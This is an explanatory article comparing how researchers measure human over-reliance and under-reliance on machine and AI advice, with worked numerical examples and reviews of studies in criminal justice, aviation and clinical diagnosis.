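# Measuring over-use and under-use of machine advice: inconsistent measures, normative baselines and what a common standard would require

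## What it means to use a machine's advice too much or too little

Machine advice is any output, such as a prediction, an alarm or a suggested diagnosis, that a person may take into account when making a decision but does not have to follow. Radiologists read mammograms with software that marks suspicious areas, some judges see a computed estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend, and pilots fly with systems that alert them to faults. Reliance is the observable act of letting the machine's output determine or change the decision. People can rely on machine advice too much or too little. Researchers have run experiments for more than thirty years to find out which they do, at first mostly with aircraft and industrial controls and more recently with artificial intelligence (AI).

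Control is one reason to leave the decision with a person. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason, complementary performance, which means that the person and the machine together score better than either would alone. This is possible in principle whenever the two make different mistakes, but the person has to take the machine's answer in the right cases. That requirement led researchers to study reliance as a subject of its own.

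### A typical study

Guo and colleagues sketch an experiment that is representative of much of the field. Two hundred participants each read the profiles of 20 criminal defendants and predict whether the police will arrest each defendant again. They judge all 20 alone, then go through the profiles a second time with an AI model's prediction next to each and give a final answer. Half of the participants see one kind of explanation with the predictions and half see another, so the researchers can compare them. For every case, the researchers have the first answer, the advice and the final answer, and they score both answers against what happened.

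The ground truth is the answer that researchers treat as correct when they score decisions. In this experiment, it is whether the defendant was re-arrested, which can differ from what really happened. If a defendant commits another crime but is not caught, the ground truth is "not re-arrested", and a participant who predicted the crime is scored as wrong.

In this design, which researchers call a sequential protocol, the person decides first, then sees the advice and may revise. It comes from psychological research on advice between humans, where it is called a judge–advisor system and the "judge" is whoever makes the final decision. In a concurrent protocol, the person sees the advice together with the case and answers once.

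The concurrent protocol does not record what the person would have answered alone. If the final answer matches the machine's, the person may have followed the machine or may have reached the same answer without it. Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey of AI Reliance* that some researchers therefore think reliance is observable only where the person's first answer differs from the advice. Guo and colleagues likewise define reliance as the probability that the decision-maker goes with the machine's recommendation, given that their own was different. A researcher using a concurrent protocol can add a group that gets no advice and compare the averages. That comparison can show that the advice changed people's answers, but not which person's answer it changed on which case.

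### Reliance and trust

Asking participants how much they trust a system does not measure how much they rely on it. Lee and See (2004) write in *Trust in Automation* that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". They define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their model, which they borrow from social psychology, beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow.

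Circumstances often keep people's use of a machine from matching their trust in it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it, but use it little because they have no time to engage it or because engaging it would take more effort than it saves. Eckhardt and colleagues describe the reverse with COMPAS, a program that classifies defendants by their risk of offending again. A judge may distrust COMPAS after a bad experience and still base sentences on it, for lack of an alternative or because it is convenient to hand over some of the responsibility. This judge would score low on a trust questionnaire even though the sentences followed the program.

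A manager who finds that staff trust a tool about as much as it deserves (Lee and See call this good calibration of trust) still does not know whether they use it well. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the tool.

### Names for the two ways of going wrong

Much of the older vocabulary comes from Parasuraman and Riley, who in a 1997 paper on humans and automation distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-reliance on it, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it, commonly after too many false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a job without regard for how this affects the performance of the people who work with the machine. Abuse can lead those people to misuse or disuse the automation.

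Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. They illustrate disuse with operators in some paper mills, who rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Both examples concern machines that run until somebody intervenes. Lee and See concede that treating reliance as on or off is a simplification. It is too coarse for advice on single cases, because the same person can take the advice on one case and refuse it on the next.

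Research on automation bias, the tendency to use a machine's cues as a shortcut in place of careful looking and thinking, uses a finer pair of terms. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, trace the phrase "automation bias" to a study by Mosier and colleagues of pilots in a simulated cockpit. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka, a member of that group, distinguishes two errors. A commission error is following a machine's directive without checking it against other available information, or despite contrary information. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* applies the same pair to medicine, where a prescriber may act on a false alert or overlook a dangerous prescription because no alert appeared.

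In Skitka's experiment, students flew a simulated aircraft. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Some had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, so students could make omission errors by missing them. On six other occasions it gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted, so students could make commission errors by obeying it. Skitka could compare omissions with those of a group that had no aid, since that group faced the same six events. No such comparison was possible for commissions, because the group without the aid received no directives.

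(A warning about words: Alberdi and colleagues note that Meyer, another researcher on warnings, reserves "reliance" for taking no action while the system is silent, and calls acting on an alarm "compliance". In most recent work on AI advice "reliance" covers both.)

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a human. Studies sometimes find the reverse preference, called algorithm appreciation. Both terms compare how people treat algorithmic and human advice, not how much they should rely on either, so algorithm aversion is not simply the opposite of automation bias. For example, someone who follows a colleague's worthless share tips nine times in ten and an algorithm's equally worthless tips five times in ten is averse to the algorithm but still follows it far too often.

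### Too much, compared with what?

Suppose one participant in the re-arrest study has the following tally over 20 defendants. Each prediction is yes or no, so when the participant and the machine disagree, exactly one of them is right.

| First answer and advice | Cases | Final answer matches the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 10 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 2 |
| Machine right, participant wrong | 6 | 3 |
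| Participant right, machine wrong | 2 | 2 |

Alone, the participant gets 12 right, and the machine alone gets 16. With the advice the participant gets 13. The advice helped a little, but this is not complementary performance, which would take at least 17. (Someone who always knew whose answer to take would reach 18.)

Eckhardt and colleagues set out a common rule that counts following wrong advice as over-reliance and not following right advice as under-reliance. The participant ended up with all four of the machine's wrong answers and refused three of its right ones, so by this rule over-reliance is the larger problem. Eckhardt and colleagues also describe a stricter version from the judge–advisor tradition, which counts over-reliance only when wrong advice turns a right first answer into a wrong one. That happened twice, while the participant stuck to a wrong answer despite right advice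 three times, so by the stricter version under-reliance is the larger problem.

Guo and colleagues object to the rule itself because it requires people to know whether the machine is right in each case, which only the ground truth can show. The rule also fails to separate the difficulty of knowing how often the machine is right in general from that of choosing well in a particular case with the information available. They propose comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. If nothing in the profiles shows which of the machine's answers are bad, the ideal decision-maker would follow the machine in all eight cases where the participant and the machine disagree, because the machine is right in six of them. The participant followed it in five, which is too little. Guo and colleagues find this contradiction in the literature. A person with a machine does better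 than the person alone but worse than the machine alone, which points to under-reliance, while researchers who apply the common rule attribute most of the lost score to accepted bad advice and conclude that people over-rely on the machine.

So far every mistake has counted equally, but the verdict can change again if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a false prediction of re-arrest, which might keep somebody in jail, does 4 units of harm and a missed re-arrest does 1. Suppose also that the machine predicts re-arrest in four of the eight disagreements and no re-arrest in the other four, and that it is right in three cases out of four in each group. Where it predicts re-arrest, following it produces one false prediction (4 units) and refusing produces three missed re-arrests (3 units), so refusing is better. Where it predicts no re-arrest, following it produces one missed re-arrest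 (1 unit) and refusing produces three false predictions (12 units), so following is better. An ideal decision-maker would therefore follow the machine four times out of eight, and the participant, who followed it five times, relied on it too much.

The participant did the same thing throughout. "Too much" has meaning only once somebody names a normative baseline, the standard of correct use against which a researcher judges the observed use. Over-reliance is using the machine's output more than the named baseline calls for, and under-reliance is using it less.

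Alberdi and colleagues make a similar point from safety engineering, in a study of software that marks possible cancers on mammograms. Readers learn from experience that unmarked areas seldom contain cancer, and because time is short, they search those areas less closely. Eventually the software misses a cancer and the reader misses it too. By Skitka's definition that is an omission error, and many people would blame complacency. Alberdi and colleagues call the behaviour "normative reliance" because it fits a rational way of deciding. A reader who relies on the marks this way can miss some cancers they would have caught alone, but miss fewer overall. They think the word "over-reliance" encourages people to misread such cases. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies the same idea to flight simulation, working out how often an operator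 with several tasks should look at the automated one before judging how often real operators looked.

Skitka's experiment avoids part of the problem. She told participants that the aid was fallible and the gauges were always accurate, so there was no doubt about which to believe when the two conflicted. Omission errors, where participants missed an event that the aid failed to flag, are harder to judge. The standard assumes that participants would have noticed the event without the aid, but they might have missed it anyway because they also had to watch a joystick task.

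### From a measured rate to harm

A hospital or court that reads one of these studies mostly wants to know how much damage to expect if it buys the machine. Three links connect the rate in the study to the damage in practice, and any one of them can fail even if the other two don't.

The measure has to count only the decisions that the advice changed. It must exclude cases where the person and the machine happened to agree, and errors that the machine causes without anyone relying on it. Alberdi and colleagues describe how false prompts take up a reader's time and attention, so that the reader may miss a target that the software marked correctly. A researcher who counts all the extra errors people make with a tool will classify these misses as over-reliance, although the reader did not follow the tool.

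The baseline has to suit the setting where people will use the machine. In the re-arrest example, a researcher who weighs all mistakes equally would advise the court to train its staff to follow the machine more often. If the court considers a false prediction of re-arrest four times worse than a missed one, that training would move staff even further from the right level of reliance.

The rates also have to carry over to practice. Someone who follows half of all wrong advice will make ten such errors in 100 cases if the machine is wrong on 20 of them, but only one if it is wrong on two. In an experiment, the researchers often choose how often the machine is wrong, as Skitka did when she planted six silences and six false directives. Alberdi and colleagues point out that a tool may reduce misses on a common kind of case but add a few on a rare, difficult kind, and that if the latter do more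 damage, total losses can rise even as total misses fall. A medical aid may also lower the risk for the average patient but raise it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group. A researcher can't detect this from a single reliance rate for everyone.

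## Choosing a measure: what each one counts

Suppose a person judges 100 yes/no cases alone, then sees a machine's answer to each one and may revise. At first, both are right in 58 cases, both are wrong in 8, only the person is right in 12, and only the machine is right in 22. The person's initial accuracy is therefore 70%, and the machine's is 80%. They disagree in 34 cases, and the person switches to the machine's answer in 18 of them: 6 of the 12 where the machine is wrong, and 12 of the 22 where it is right. Where the two agree, the person keeps the answer.

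A researcher can describe these decisions with any of the following measures.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right final answers | All cases | 76/100 = 76% |
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the machine's | All cases | 84/100 = 84% |
| Switch rate | Changes to the machine's answer | Initial disagreements | 18/34 = 53% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Right final answers after an initial disagreement | Initial disagreements | 18/34 = 53% |
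| Over-reliance, as usually counted | Final answers that match wrong advice | Cases with wrong advice | 14/20 = 70% |
| Under-reliance, as usually counted | Final answers that differ from right advice | Cases with right advice | 10/80 = 12.5% |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers that the person changes to match right advice | Wrong first answers that meet right advice | 12/22 = 55% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers that the person keeps against wrong advice | Right first answers that meet wrong advice | 6/12 = 50% |

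(The two results of 18/34 are a coincidence. One counts 12 good switches and 6 bad ones, the other counts 12 good switches and 6 right answers that the person kept.)

### Accuracy, agreement and switching

Accuracy is the measure closest to what a hospital or court cares about, but it mixes the person's skill, the machine's skill and the use of the advice. Someone who scores 70% alone and 76% with advice gets the same result as someone who scores 76% alone and ignores the advice. Accuracy is more informative when reported with the scores of the person and the machine working alone. If the machine scores 80%, the first person gained six points over working alone and fell four short of the machine.

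The six-point gain is also a net figure. The advice led to 12 corrected errors (wrong first answers changed to right ones) and 6 induced errors (right first answers changed to wrong ones). Six corrected errors and no induced ones would produce the same gain. In a hospital, the induced errors would mean six patients misdiagnosed by doctors who had the right diagnosis before seeing the advice.

The agreement rate is easy to calculate, even in a concurrent protocol. But it also counts cases where the person already agreed with the machine before seeing its advice, which make up 66 of the 84 matches in the example. A person and a machine that are each right on 95% of yes/no cases will agree on at least 90% of them, even if neither influences the other.

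The switch rate leaves out these coincidental matches, but it does not separate good switches from bad ones. If all 18 switches had fallen on cases where the machine was right, the person's accuracy would have been 88%. If the person had switched in all 12 cases where the machine was wrong and in 6 where it was right, accuracy would have been 64%. The switch rate would have been 53% and the agreement rate 84% in both scenarios.

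### Over-reliance and under-reliance as usually counted

By the common rule, the person in the example followed 70% of the wrong advice and refused only 12.5% of the right advice. A manager would probably take this for over-use and train staff to be more sceptical. But the person reached only 76% with the help of a machine that scores 80% by itself, and would have gained four points by copying every answer. That suggests under-use, and it is the same contradiction that Guo and colleagues found in the literature. (Their ideal decision-maker, knowing only how often each side wins a disagreement, would have followed the machine all 34 times.)

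In 8 of the 14 cases counted here as over-reliance, the person had already made the same mistake alone, so the error did not come from following the machine. We can compare four people who start with the same first answers and see the same advice, but use it differently.

| Use of the advice | Accuracy | Agreement | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
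| Ignores it | 70% | 66% | 40% | 27.5% | 0% | 100% |
| As in the example | 76% | 84% | 70% | 12.5% | 55% | 50% |
| Always follows it | 80% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always picks the right side in a disagreement | 92% | 88% | 40% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Someone who never looks at the machine and someone who resolves every disagreement perfectly both have an over-reliance rate of 40%. Someone who always follows the advice has the worst possible over-reliance rate but scores higher than the person in the example.

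Comparing the 70% over-reliance rate directly with the 12.5% under-reliance rate is also misleading because they have different denominators. The first is 14 cases of following bad advice out of the 20 times the machine is wrong, and the second is 10 cases of refusing good advice out of the 80 times it is right. One more case of following bad advice would add 5 points to the first rate, while one more case of refusing good advice would add 1.25 points to the second.

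Researchers don't all use the same formula either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance in two ways. A table counts every wrong answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, while the appendix counts only induced errors and divides them by all initial disagreements. The appendix's formula lowers over-reliance in the example from 70% to 18% (6/34). The appendix also divides cases of under-reliance by all initial disagreements, which raises under-reliance from 12.5% to 29% (10/34). Under-reliance is then the larger problem, as it is under the stricter count in the re-arrest example.

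### Leaving out the cases where both agree

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. An earlier paper, *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022), had proposed measuring appropriate reliance on two dimensions. Schemmer and colleagues object that the usual rates include answers that merely coincide with the advice. They think it makes an ethical difference whether AI advice caused a mistake or the person would have made it anyway. So they drop every case where the person's first answer and the advice are both right or both wrong. They then calculate relative AI reliance from the cases where only the advice was right, and relative self-reliance from the cases where only the first answer was right.

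Neither ratio means much alone. Someone who always ignores the machine scores 100% on self-reliance and 0% on AI reliance, and someone who always copies it scores the reverse. Tossing a coin over every disagreement gives about 50% on both. The two ratios add up to about 100% in all three cases, and only a higher sum is evidence that the person can tell good advice from bad. In the example, the person switched in 55% of the disagreements where the machine was right and in 50% of those where it was wrong, so the sum is 105%, hardly better than tossing a coin.

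The same sum casts doubt on one of Schemmer and colleagues' conclusions. They asked 199 people to say whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's answer. Participants who got no explanations had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues take the second number to mean that participants could recognise wrong advice well, but the sum is only 101.5%. Participants switched in about 30% of the disagreements where the AI was right and about 28% of those where it was wrong, so they seem to have mostly stuck to their own answers, with little regard to whether the AI was right. A second group also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI. Their relative AI reliance was 38.9% and their relative self-reliance 69.5%, a sum of 108%. This looks like a small gain in telling good advice from bad, although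 the difference in AI reliance only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05).

The ratios can also be based on very few cases. Each participant in that experiment judged 16 reviews, and the AI was wrong on eight of them. Participants got about 55% right alone, so a typical relative self-reliance score came from four or five decisions. If a participant gets all eight of the AI's wrong cases wrong alone, the score is undefined because its denominator is zero.

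Leaving out cases where the person and the machine initially agree can also hide harm from the advice. A doctor who is unsure of a wrong diagnosis might order another test, but not if the machine gives the same wrong diagnosis. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance leave this case out, and an accuracy figure would not show that the advice contributed to the error.

### The dominance measures

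Another family of measures keeps all the cases. Raees and Papangelis trace it to *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, a 2023 paper by Cabitza and others on whether a technology's influence on its users does good or harm. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible combinations. Raees and Papangelis list the names used for these combinations in each approach.

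| First answer, advice, final answer | Cases in the example | Common rule | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 8 | Over-reliance | (left out) | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | (left out) | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong, right, wrong | 10 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
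| Wrong, right, right | 12 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right, wrong, wrong | 6 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right, wrong, right | 6 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right, right, wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | (left out) | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right, right, right | 58 | Appropriate reliance | (left out) | Beneficial reliance |

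"Over-reliance" is an unfortunate term here because it doesn't mean relying too much. Someone who corrects an error thanks to good advice shows "beneficial over-reliance". An over-reliance figure from this tradition therefore measures something different from one based on the common rule.

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, turn the eight counts into scores. Deference is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the machine's answer, so it is the switch rate under another name. Determination is the share in which the person doesn't. Their score for automation bias compares right first answers that gave way to wrong advice with right first answers that survived it. It is the logarithm of an odds ratio. With N for the number of cases, a for the answers that gave way and b for those that survived, the score is

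log [ (a / (N − a)) / (b / (N − b)) ].

Zero means the two outcomes were equally common, and a higher score means more bias. In the example a and b are both 6, so the score is zero. The same formula gives "self-anchoring bias", the tendency to keep one's own answer, if a is the number of wrong first answers the person kept despite correct advice (10) and b is the number they changed (12). The result is −0.2. These scores suggest neither bias, whereas the usual rates suggested over-use and the comparison with the machine's score suggested under-use.

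Zero is a strange score for "no bias", however, because in the example it means that people abandoned half of their right first answers when the advice was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues found negative automation bias in all their experiments with clinicians and call it negligible. They give a pooled score of −1.83 in their text and −1.50 in a table. These scores mean that clinicians abandoned between one in seven and one in five of their right first answers when the advice was wrong. Whether this is negligible depends on how the errors affect patients.

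Cabitza and colleagues also propose a single score for appropriate reliance. It is the share of all cases in which the person resolves a disagreement correctly, overrules the advice when both person and advice are wrong, becomes more confident when both are right, or becomes less confident when both are wrong. In the example, 18 cases certainly count. Another 66 depend on how the person's confidence changed, so the score could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.84. Cabitza and colleagues class a score under 0.2 as "insufficient" and one above 0.6 as "excellent", so the same answers could receive either rating.

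The pooled score was 0.28, which was classed as poor. In the experiments, the AI contradicted the clinician's first opinion in 27% of cases. Clinicians who resolved all those disagreements correctly, but whose confidence never changed, would score about 0.27. A clinician who is already completely confident of a correct diagnosis cannot become more confident when the AI agrees. The low score is therefore weak evidence that clinicians used the advice badly.

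### Six groups of clinicians

The experiments behind these scores are still useful because the clinicians made realistic diagnoses, and because Cabitza and colleagues computed several measures on the same decisions. Twelve radiologists read knee scans, seven orthopaedic specialists looked for fractures in spinal X-rays, and 21 medical professionals classified electrocardiograms. Another 274 judged endoscopy videos or images in three experiments. Everyone gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one.

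| Task | Deference (switch rate) | Self-anchoring bias | Appropriate reliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 0.13 | 1.80 | 0.27 |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.44 | −1.30 | 0.39 |
| Electrocardiograms | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

The electrocardiogram readers switched more often than any group except the X-ray readers, but they have the lowest score for appropriate reliance. The radiologists reading knee scans switched least by far, yet their appropriate reliance score is about the same as the score of the endoscopists looking for inflammation, who switched twice as often. Someone choosing between these tools would rank them differently depending on the measure. Part of the spread surely comes from differences in the tasks, the clinicians and how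 often the AI was wrong.

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues studied over 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in the same medical areas. Final diagnoses matched the AI's in up to 81% of cases, but the effect of the advice on the quality of decisions varied a lot between areas. They also report a self-anchoring bias of 6.94 for the knee scans, which is on a different scale from the 1.80 in the table. The formula in their list has no logarithm, so "no bias" is 1 instead of 0. The logarithm of 6.94 is about 1.9, which is close to the table's figure.

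### Weight of advice

When people make numerical estimates, they rarely match the machine's exactly, and "switching" is a matter of degree. The usual measure is the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, divided by the distance between that estimate and the advice. It is 0 if the person doesn't move and 1 if they adopt the advice completely. A pathologist who first estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees a machine's estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5.

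*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes several problems with this weight. If the first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero. The weight is negative when people move away from the advice and greater than 1 when they overshoot it, as sometimes happens. Many researchers clip such values to 0 or 1, which can hide how strong the influence was. An alternative formula divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. The result is always between 0 and 1, but it ignores direction. In the example above, a pathologist who goes from 40% up to 45% and one who goes from 40% down to 30% both score 0.25, although the second moved away from the machine's advice.

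Groups with the same mean weight can also need different training. A mean of 0.5 can come from a group in which everyone moves halfway toward the machine's advice, or from one in which half the people copy the machine and the other half ignore it.

Regression can also estimate the weights. Rosbach and colleagues predicted each final estimate from the pathologist's own earlier estimate and the AI's, and found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the pathologist's. Regression works even when the two estimates coincide on some images. But it cannot separate their weights cleanly if the estimates are strongly correlated, as they often will be when a person and a machine look at the same image.

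None of these versions accounts for whether the advice was good. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, and a study of general practitioners who moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimates of cancer risk. They mention 50% as generally rational for independent, well-intentioned advice. But this can't be right for a machine that is far better or far worse than the person, so we can't tell whether a weight of 0.54 is too high or too low without comparing the person's errors with the machine's.

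### Two things called automation bias

Rosbach and colleagues also report an automation bias rate of 7%. Their 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimates available. A laboratory test on the tissue needs at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues treated an estimate as correct if it was on the correct side of that threshold. They counted the cases where an expert's first estimate was correct but the AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate were both wrong, then divided by the total number of estimates made with AI.

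The denominator includes every case where the AI was right or the pathologist was initially wrong. The same calculation for the 100-case example gives 6%, although the person there abandoned half of their correct answers when the AI's advice was wrong. So the 7% could come from pathologists who seldom received wrong advice but usually followed it, or from pathologists who often received it but usually resisted.

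Some of the 7% may not be due to the AI, since people who estimate the same thing twice, two weeks apart, rarely give the same number. A small change near the 25% line can turn a correct estimate into a wrong one. A frequency also leaves out the size of the errors. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same term for a difference in accuracy. In this preprint, 21 clinicians each read four children's case files and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the files, they had software that highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. When the software was right, 62.5% of the clinicians' decisions were right (20 of 32). When it was wrong, 40% of their decisions were right (4 of 10). Leroy and colleagues call this gap characteristic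 of automation bias.

They did not record a first answer, so the gap may partly reflect how hard the cases were. Cases that a machine gets wrong are often hard for people too. In the 100-case example, before seeing any advice, the person is right in 72.5% of the cases that the machine gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. The software in the autism study was wrong on only two children. For one of them, 3 of 6 clinicians decided correctly without the software and 2 of 6 with it. The overall gap was not statistically significant, but a difference between trainees and fully trained clinicians was. Trainees got none of their 4 decisions right when the software was wrong and 11 of 16 when it was right, while trained clinicians did slightly better when it was wrong. This may well be a real effect of experience, but it rests on ten decisions with wrong advice.

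The two papers' figures for automation bias, 7% in pathology and 22.5 percentage points in autism diagnosis, can't be meaningfully compared, because the first is a share of decisions and the second is a difference between two accuracies.

### What researchers choose in practice

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis review, ten use the common rule, ten use the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two use the dominance approach. Sixteen report accuracy, eight the agreement rate and eight the switch rate. Thirteen report an over-reliance rate, but only eight of those also report an under-reliance rate. A warning label that made everyone distrust the machine would look like a success if only the over-reliance rate were reported.

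These experiments are probably more careful than most. Raees and Papangelis left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, because those measures cannot show whether reliance was appropriate.

In medicine, fewer researchers study reliance at all. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirty-three studies measured how well clinicians performed with the AI, 20 measured what they thought of it, and 18 measured their actions in response to its advice. Only five measured all three. Of the 18 that measured actions, eight used agreement and seven used some form of switching, including two that used the weight of advice. Two measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice, under the name "overreliance" or "automation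 bias".

This may help explain why results in medicine look inconsistent. If an AI tool fails to improve diagnoses, the clinicians may have ignored good advice or accepted good and bad advice alike. A study that measures only performance can't distinguish these two problems, which need opposite remedies.

### Why a trust questionnaire is no substitute

Questionnaires are inexpensive, and researchers can add them to any study. Their results also have some connection to behaviour: Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which clinicians who initially had a negative attitude to AI agreed with its recommendations less often. But none of the studies in their review tested whether initial attitudes affected performance, so the review doesn't show whether the advice these clinicians rejected was correct.

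Schemmer and colleagues' experiment with hotel reviews shows that a questionnaire can miss a change in behaviour. Participants rated statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.45 in the group without explanations and 4.40 in the group with them, but relative AI reliance was nine points higher with explanations.

Even an honest answer about trust gives one number for the whole machine, while using the machine well means following its advice in some cases and not in others. Asking about each case separately does not solve this. In the autism study, clinicians rated their confidence from 0 to 2 after every decision. Their average rating was 1.31 when the software was right and 1.40 when it was wrong.

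### Matching the measure to the question

If the question is whether people do better with the machine, the right measure is their accuracy with it, compared with the accuracy of the person alone and of the machine alone. A hospital worried about new mistakes should also ask for induced and corrected errors per 100 cases, side by side. The 7% in the pathology study is a reasonable estimate of new mistakes for an AI that is wrong about as often as the one in that study.

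The switch rate shows whether advice changes yes/no answers, and the weight of advice, reported with its full distribution, shows whether it changes numerical estimates. Agreement with the machine is a poor substitute. It makes sense only when people gave no answer before seeing the advice, and even then only when compared with the agreement between the machine and a group that never saw its advice.

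Measuring whether people can tell good advice from bad requires both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, along with the number of cases behind each. If a study's design doesn't allow participants to answer before they see the advice, the closest substitute is to compare accuracy on the same cases with and without advice, separately for cases the machine gets right and cases it gets wrong.

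None of these measures supplies the normative baseline needed to judge whether someone relies on advice "too much" or "too little". In the example, even someone who resolves every disagreement correctly can't get the usual over-reliance rate below 40%, so its ideal value of zero isn't that baseline, although it seems to be.

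## Designing the study: choices that move the result

Two researchers who use the same measure can still get very different results from similar people and machines. The results depend on when participants see the advice, how often it is wrong, who the participants are, what they stand to gain, and whom or what the researcher compares them with.

### Advice before or after a first answer

Switch rates, counts of induced errors, the two relative reliance measures and the ideal decision-maker that Guo and colleagues propose all require a first answer, given before people see the advice. But asking for that answer changes how people use the advice. To follow a machine that disagrees with them, they have to reconsider a case they had finished and admit a mistake, whereas people who see the advice together with the case can start from it.

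*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the timing of AI advice affects how people use it. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven of them saw the AI's flags together with the image, and the other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw the flags at once reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the others. On findings where radiologists usually agree with each other, those who saw the flags at once were slightly more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and slightly less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%).

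The eight radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that initially disagreed with the AI. The AI's flags will probably have more influence than this switch rate suggests if a hospital displays them from the start, so a hospital could easily read too much into the rate and conclude that radiologists ignore the tool.

The study had 19 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Earlier experiments with lay participants also had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one where answering before seeing the advice made people less likely to follow it when it was wrong, one where answering first slightly improved their predictions, and one where the order made no difference.

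(Overall agreement with the AI, 91% in one group and 89% in the other, says little here. The AI flagged only 11% of the possible findings, so a radiologist who never reported anything would also have matched it 89% of the time.)

It therefore matters whether participants saw the advice at the same point as people will see it at work. A researcher who needs first answers but doesn't want participants to feel committed to them can collect them in a separate session, as Rosbach and colleagues did with a two-week gap. Some ordinary inconsistency will then look like influence from the AI. Another option is to use a control group. For experiments in which nobody gave a first answer, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates acceptance by comparing the average answers of people with and without advice on each case. If people with advice end up further from it than the control group, the case counts as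 zero acceptance. With small groups this can happen by chance, which distorts average acceptance.

### How often the machine is wrong

If a tool is wrong on 2% of cases, a participant who judges 50 cases will see one wrong suggestion on average and has a 36% chance of seeing none. Each participant would have to judge about 600 cases to see a dozen wrong suggestions, so researchers plant errors or pick cases that the machine gets wrong.

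The best-known example is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
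|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, which publishes the journal. The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average.

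This is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists at every level of experience, and that experience offers some protection. Gaps this large are unlikely to have arisen only because the 12 mammograms were harder. But the radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so we don't know how many of the 12 they would have got wrong without one.

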